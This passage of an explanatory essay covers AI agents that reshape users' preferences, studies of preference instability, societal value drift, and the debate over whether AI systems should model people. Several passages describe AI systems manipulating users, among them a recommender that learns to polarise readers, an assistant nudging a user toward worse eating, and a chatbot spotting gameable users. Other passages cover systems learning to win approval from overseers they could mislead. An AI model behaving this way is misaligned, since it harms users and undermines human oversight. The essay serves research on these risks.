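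Even selves that the agent could create only by manipulation have a veto. For example, if the agent could either teach Bob to check his sources or turn him into a conspiracy theorist, the conspiracy theorist could veto the teaching. A more persuasive agent could create more selves, each with a veto, and so may have fewer acceptable policies. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action would be unambiguously good, the designer should consider whether to build the system at all. This may be too cautious for an AI personal trainer, because its customers pay to be pushed when they are reluctant to exercise.

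### Changes that come about in the right way

Some researchers ask how a preference changed instead of whether the earlier or later self is right. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that people's values change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems increasingly affect how values change. A designer therefore has to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones, as an agent would if it locked every user into their initial tastes.

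Nora Ammann has tried to say what makes a preference change legitimate. In one of her examples, a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz and goes to concerts until he loves it. In another, a woman joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, so the difference in legitimacy must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far people direct the change themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who comes to love jazz because a recommender kept playing videos about it falls somewhere between these two cases.

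The reader of the article recommender is also in between. She could cancel the politics articles at any time, but after forty of them she no longer wants to, so her freedom to stop protects her less as her taste changes. The test may also be too strict for irreversible changes that people choose knowingly, such as having a child. Ammann offers her account only as a starting point.

Higher-order preferences, or preferences about what to prefer, offer another test. Harry Frankfurt made the idea well known in 1971 with the example of an addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. David George used it in *Preference Pollution* (2001) to judge whether people are better off after their tastes change. When Alice told her assistant to refuse her future requests, she may have been expressing a higher-order preference not to crave fast food. If so, an agent that strengthened the craving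 would be acting against her, even if she enjoyed the burgers.

But higher-order preferences can change too. Judging that change would require third-order preferences, and so on without end. George replies that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that we can still judge welfare as long as the two orders don't change together. But an agent could change both together. In Carroll and colleagues' version of Alice's story, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up happy both to eat badly and to be someone who does. Their model also cannot directly express a preference about which reward function to have.

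Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and make the formation of preferences the thing that designers should govern. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. The layers can conflict, and interaction shapes all of them. Even asking can change the answer, since more people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. If asking a user what she wants partly creates the answer, an agent can't simply measure her preferences and then leave them alone. Kanwal and Tran want the development of a user's preferences to be

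- coherent;
- endorsed by the user on reflection;
- grounded in good information;
- protected from manipulation;
- empowering when the future is uncertain.

These conditions can conflict. Becoming a parent or losing one's faith may break sharply with earlier values, and a system that protected coherence might discourage both. Someone also has to decide what counts as manipulation or good information, which raises much of the original question again. Having the agent itself govern preference change adds another risk. Rewarding it for keeping the user's preferences on an acceptable course deliberately gives it a reason to steer them, which a path-specific objective does not. A mistake in the definition of "acceptable" would then affect the user directly.

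### Telling a change of mind from noise

An agent needs to know that a preference has changed before it can ask whether the change is legitimate. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how steady people's moral judgements are when nobody is trying to influence them. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order each time. The researchers analysed responses from the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

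People departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were least consistent on pairs that required more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, but the correlation was only −0.12. Splitting the participants at the median on both measures gave four groups:

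| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | Steady | 147 |
| Steady | Changing | 49 |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 |
| Unsteady | Changing | 153 |

Neural networks trained on one person's choices made mistakes more often for the last group than for the first. With one training method, the difference was 16 percentage points. Predictions for the last group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

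Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random noise, partly because people wavered more on pairs they found difficult. This is weak evidence that people's values changed, because a Boltzmann-rational person with fixed preferences would also waver most between patients who seem almost equally deserving. The growing disagreement between sessions is better evidence, though the effect is small.

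Even a clear trend can have two explanations. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people with steady answers relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case an agent should follow their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what matters to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need to collect people's reasons. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary cases over a few days, so the study can't show how much a doctor's judgement changes over a career.

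An agent that treated every change in a user's answers as a change in their values would sometimes be responding to noise. It could also wrongly conclude that it had caused changes that would have happened anyway.

### Values that change across a society

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when everyone has a personal assistant and society keeps changing. Let V be a user's values, M her assistant's model of them, and E the values that would serve her best in present social conditions. If we leave out random changes and the influence of other people, each step changes the first two as follows:

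change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant learns about the user at rate λ, and she learns from society at rate w. The remaining number, α, measures how strongly the assistant draws her towards its picture of her. Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength", because they assume people trust a closely aligned assistant more and so let it influence them more.

If E moves at a constant speed, the equations imply that she ends up (1 + α/λ)/w steps behind it. With w = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, she is 10 steps behind if the assistant has no influence (α = 0) and 30 steps behind if α = 0.1. In this model, the assistant has no goal for her values and holds her back only because its picture of her is always slightly out of date.

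In the full model, people use an assistant more when it matches their own values, whether or not those values still suit their society. A user's values and her assistant's can therefore stay close, and she can keep trusting the match, while both diverge from everyone else's. Tomašev and colleagues conclude from their analysis and simulations that a fixed alignment strength risks locking people into old values, and that an alignment strength that adapts over time may be better.

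This conclusion depends on E. The model assumes that each social environment has a best set of values and counts distance from it as a loss, so it presupposes an answer to which values should count. It treats someone who resists a cruel new norm the same as someone whose assistant has kept her values out of date. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change can be morally necessary, but their equations would still count that resistance as a loss.

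## Would it be safer for an agent not to model people?

Most of the remedies described so far need a good model of the user, to estimate what she wants or to predict how she would have developed without the agent. But an agent can also use such a model to manipulate her, so some researchers have asked whether advanced AI systems could do useful work without modelling people.

### The case against human models

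In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urge safety researchers to put more effort into approaches that don't depend on human models. They use the term for models of the procedures people use to judge outcomes, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available, rather than models of what people want on reflection. An agent that relies on a human model may therefore produce things that people approve of but don't actually want.

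An agent's model of people weakens any check that people carry out on it. Suppose an AI system designs a transport network for a new city, and its developers first test it on invented cities. If the system has a detailed model of transport and no model of people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models what people find convincing, their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject.

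Suppose half of the designs are good, and the developers approve every good design and 20% of the bad ones. Their approval then raises the probability that a design is good from 50% to 83%. If the system can get 90% of its bad designs approved, approval raises that probability only to 53%.

Avoiding human models would not remove the problem entirely. Developers who reject every odd-looking design and adjust the system until its designs look right also select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when the developers change the system, not throughout the system's own search for a design.

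Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A sign error in the objective of a puzzle-solving program makes it fail at puzzles, but the same error in a program that represents human preferences could make it pursue what people most want to avoid. A system with a good psychological model could also work out which mistakes its supervisors are likely to make, and Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. Even if a system represents its users' values correctly, others could make threats against those values to control what it does.

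Their remaining arguments depend on how human-like the models become. A sufficiently detailed model of a person, far more detailed than the article recommender's table of predicted ratings, might have experiences of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". Yudkowsky notes that an efficient system might calculate with probabilities over many possible people instead of ever simulating a specific one, but he doesn't think this rules out mind crime. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a model of goal-directed people might contain parts with goals of their own, although they think modelling people increases this risk only slightly.

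### An agent barred from modelling minds

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a system that could understand objects and technology but not minds. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, defines it as an AI that may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" is Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks on request. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided describing what goes on inside people's heads.

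This restriction would be hard to enforce. The designer would need a reliable way to tell when the system was modelling a person, or something that people partly affect, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity. The designer would also need to know that the approved models were not themselves conscious. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject before the system models it, but if the system took up a new subject every second, they would have to make 86,400 decisions a day.

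In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two reasons to think the idea was unlikely to matter. He would be shocked if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. If a system is safe only until it starts thinking about people, he argued, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way.

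A ban on modelling people limits what an agent can do to its user, but it doesn't change what the agent gains by influencing her. Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, points out that an AI told to maximise a quantity that depends on the user's reaction is also being told to optimise the user. His example is an AI that maximises the probability that it carries out its user's instructions. If it succeeds at hard tasks 60% of the time and at easy ones 95% of the time, it can raise its success rate by 35 percentage points by getting her to ask for easy tasks instead of hard ones, even if she needed the hard ones done. The designer can prevent this by treating her instructions as fixed, much as a path-specific objective does with a reader's tastes.

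An agent can also learn to influence its users by trial and error. The simulated recommender that learned to polarise its readers used Q-learning, which needs no explicit model of how readers change, so banning such models would not have stopped it.

### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, who led the study of learned biases in mazes, accepted much of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning but thought researchers should expect AI systems to contain human models and learn to deal with them. His main argument was that an agent with enough information about what people want to be very useful already understands people well, so it poses the risks Kumar and Garrabrant describe. Each bit of this information halves the number of behaviours the agent has to choose between, so ten bits pick out one in 1,024. A general preference for plans with few side effects provides only a few bits.

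Kumar and Garrabrant had acknowledged part of this. They wrote that it isn't obvious how people would get from a system that proves theorems to a better future, and that designers who try to write out a task in full usually leave out something they care about.

Shah also doubted that developers would hold off on building more useful systems that model people. Safer but less useful systems help only if nobody builds the more useful ones before solving the problems with human models. He thought preventing that would take either very strong global coordination or a single developer with a sudden, large lead.

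In a discussion recorded in February 2021, Shah and Garrabrant focused on another drawback, the loss of human oversight. Developers can train a system on its results alone, or they can also have people judge its reasoning, in which case the system learns about people from those judgements. Shah thought this would greatly increase what a physics system learned about people but would make almost no difference to a system for sales and marketing. Developers who want to keep human information out may therefore have to stop checking the reasoning. They might also have to use something like evolution to let the system discover how to reason, and it could then reason in ways that people find hard to understand.

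Garrabrant had changed his main argument by then. He now stressed that an overseer might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He thought it much harder to distinguish legitimate thinking about people from planning to manipulate them, so an overseer who allows a system to think about people would have trouble spotting manipulative plans.

By the end, both thought that a plan without human models would probably fail. Garrabrant still wanted people to investigate it, because he was not satisfied with any of the alternatives and the two approaches carried different kinds of risk. Shah thought that having humans oversee systems that do model people was more than a hundred times as likely to work, and he would not have put resources into the other plan. He also thought that a physics-only system would be safer only while it was not much smarter than people.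 A far more capable one might seek resources and learn about people to get them, without ever having learned to help anyone.

### What capable agents have to learn

An agent may learn a model of people even if its designer leaves one out. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that this happens with models of the environment in general. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities with bounded error.

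Their agent can pursue many goals, each of which is a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose a recommender can pursue any goal, and its reader clicks on 30% of news articles. We ask it to send her ten news articles, aim for either at most k clicks or more than k, and show its choice by its first action. If k is 2, she will click more than twice with probability 62%, so a perfect agent aims for more. If k is 3, she will click at most three times with probability 65%, so it aims for fewer. We can infer from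 this switch that her click rate is between about 26% and 36%. With a hundred articles, the range would narrow to between 29.6% and 30.6%. A program that had learned nothing about her click rate could not reliably switch at the right point, whatever its design.

Even an unreliable agent must have learned a lot if it can pursue long goals. When P is 0.3 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. The bound is less informative about rare events. When P is 0.02, the less reliable agent's error could be as large as 0.028, which is more than P, so the agent might not have learned that the event can happen.

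Richens and colleagues tested the method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Neither assumption suits an agent with a user, whose tastes and beliefs the agent can't see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires the agent to be competent at fewer goals.

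By contrast, an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model, although it may have one. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't use such an agent's choices to bound the probability of any single transition. If a recommender with a one-day horizon always sends news because news gets the most clicks, we can infer that news gets more clicks than essays, but the click rate for news could be 90% or 9%.

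Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved a related result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To judge the patients' risks without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, so it excludes a recommender that changes its reader. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend it.

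### What this means for agents that serve people

A designer can't expect to build a general personal assistant that knows nothing about people. When an agent's goals depend on how people react, the environment's transition probabilities include the probabilities of those reactions. An assistant that succeeds at a wide range of long tasks of this kind must therefore have learned to predict people's reactions, whether or not its designer gave it a user model. If it also copes when its user changes jobs or falls ill, the earlier theorem suggests that it must know something about the causes of her reactions, which may include her moods and beliefs.

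The later theorem is still compatible with something like a behaviorist genie. The model it guarantees can consist entirely of probabilities of observable events, such as a click after a headline, so the agent doesn't have to simulate anybody's thoughts. Richens and colleagues also make clear that they have proved only that the agent's policy contains a model, and that the agent might not use it to plan.

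The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails if the agent can change its user permanently, because it can't then return her to her earlier state. The agent may well have learned about the changes people would most want it to avoid, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has.

None of this requires a narrow agent to model people. According to *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), an agent competent at a restricted set of tasks encodes a partial world model covering the actions those tasks involve. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. A program can be excellent at predicting how proteins fold without knowing how people react to anything.

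Some tasks that look narrow still involve people. A transport network has to suit its passengers, and Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them.

### Restrictions for systems trained on human text

Kumar and Garrabrant noted in 2019 that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated virtual world. Today's chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human text, and researchers have found representations of users' attributes in their activations. For these systems, avoiding human models would mean removing ones they have already learned. Some researchers are deliberately adding models of people to agents. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an agent that combines a world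 model with an explicit model of its partners, because simple prediction treats the partners' behaviour as noise.

The proposal therefore looks impractical as a general policy for AI, but a designer can still restrict a system to certain domains. Shah himself favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. The case for restriction is strongest where a program can check the results, as with formal mathematical proofs, because a correct proof checker will reject an invalid proof, however persuasive it is. That solves the auditing problem even if the system knows a lot about people. The other risks remain if the system started out as a language model, since it could still use what it knows about people outside the proof.

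Developers can also limit what a system stores about each user. A chatbot that keeps nothing from past conversations can't build up a record of someone's weaknesses over months. But it may not need one, since the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained could pick out gameable users within a single conversation. The article recommender could work without storing anything about its readers. Once its designer has found that politics earns the highest total over a year, the program can send every reader politics every morning.

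Another option is to restrict the kind of user model. If the recommender's model gives each topic one fixed rating, the program can't plan to change a reader's tastes, because its model can't represent the change. This is a small version of the behaviorist genie. Like any fixed user model, it can go wrong if its data come from readers whose tastes an earlier program had already changed.

Forbidding only manipulation would be more convenient than limiting how a system models people, but it requires a definition of manipulation precise enough for a machine. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews attempts to define manipulation and related ideas, and argues that none of them helps much in building an AI that can talk to people without trying to manipulate their desires. If that is right, a limit on modelling may be easier to enforce than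 a ban on manipulation, even though it also rules out a lot of harmless help.

Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract the models that capable agents learn and use them to check the agents' plans. For the article recommender, an auditor could check whether its prediction of tomorrow's rating for politics depends on whether it sends politics today. If it does, the program has learned that it can change the reader's tastes, and the auditor can discover this before the program sends the reader forty politics articles. So far, Richens and colleagues have extracted models only from agents in small artificial environments, and they leave methods for larger systems to future work.
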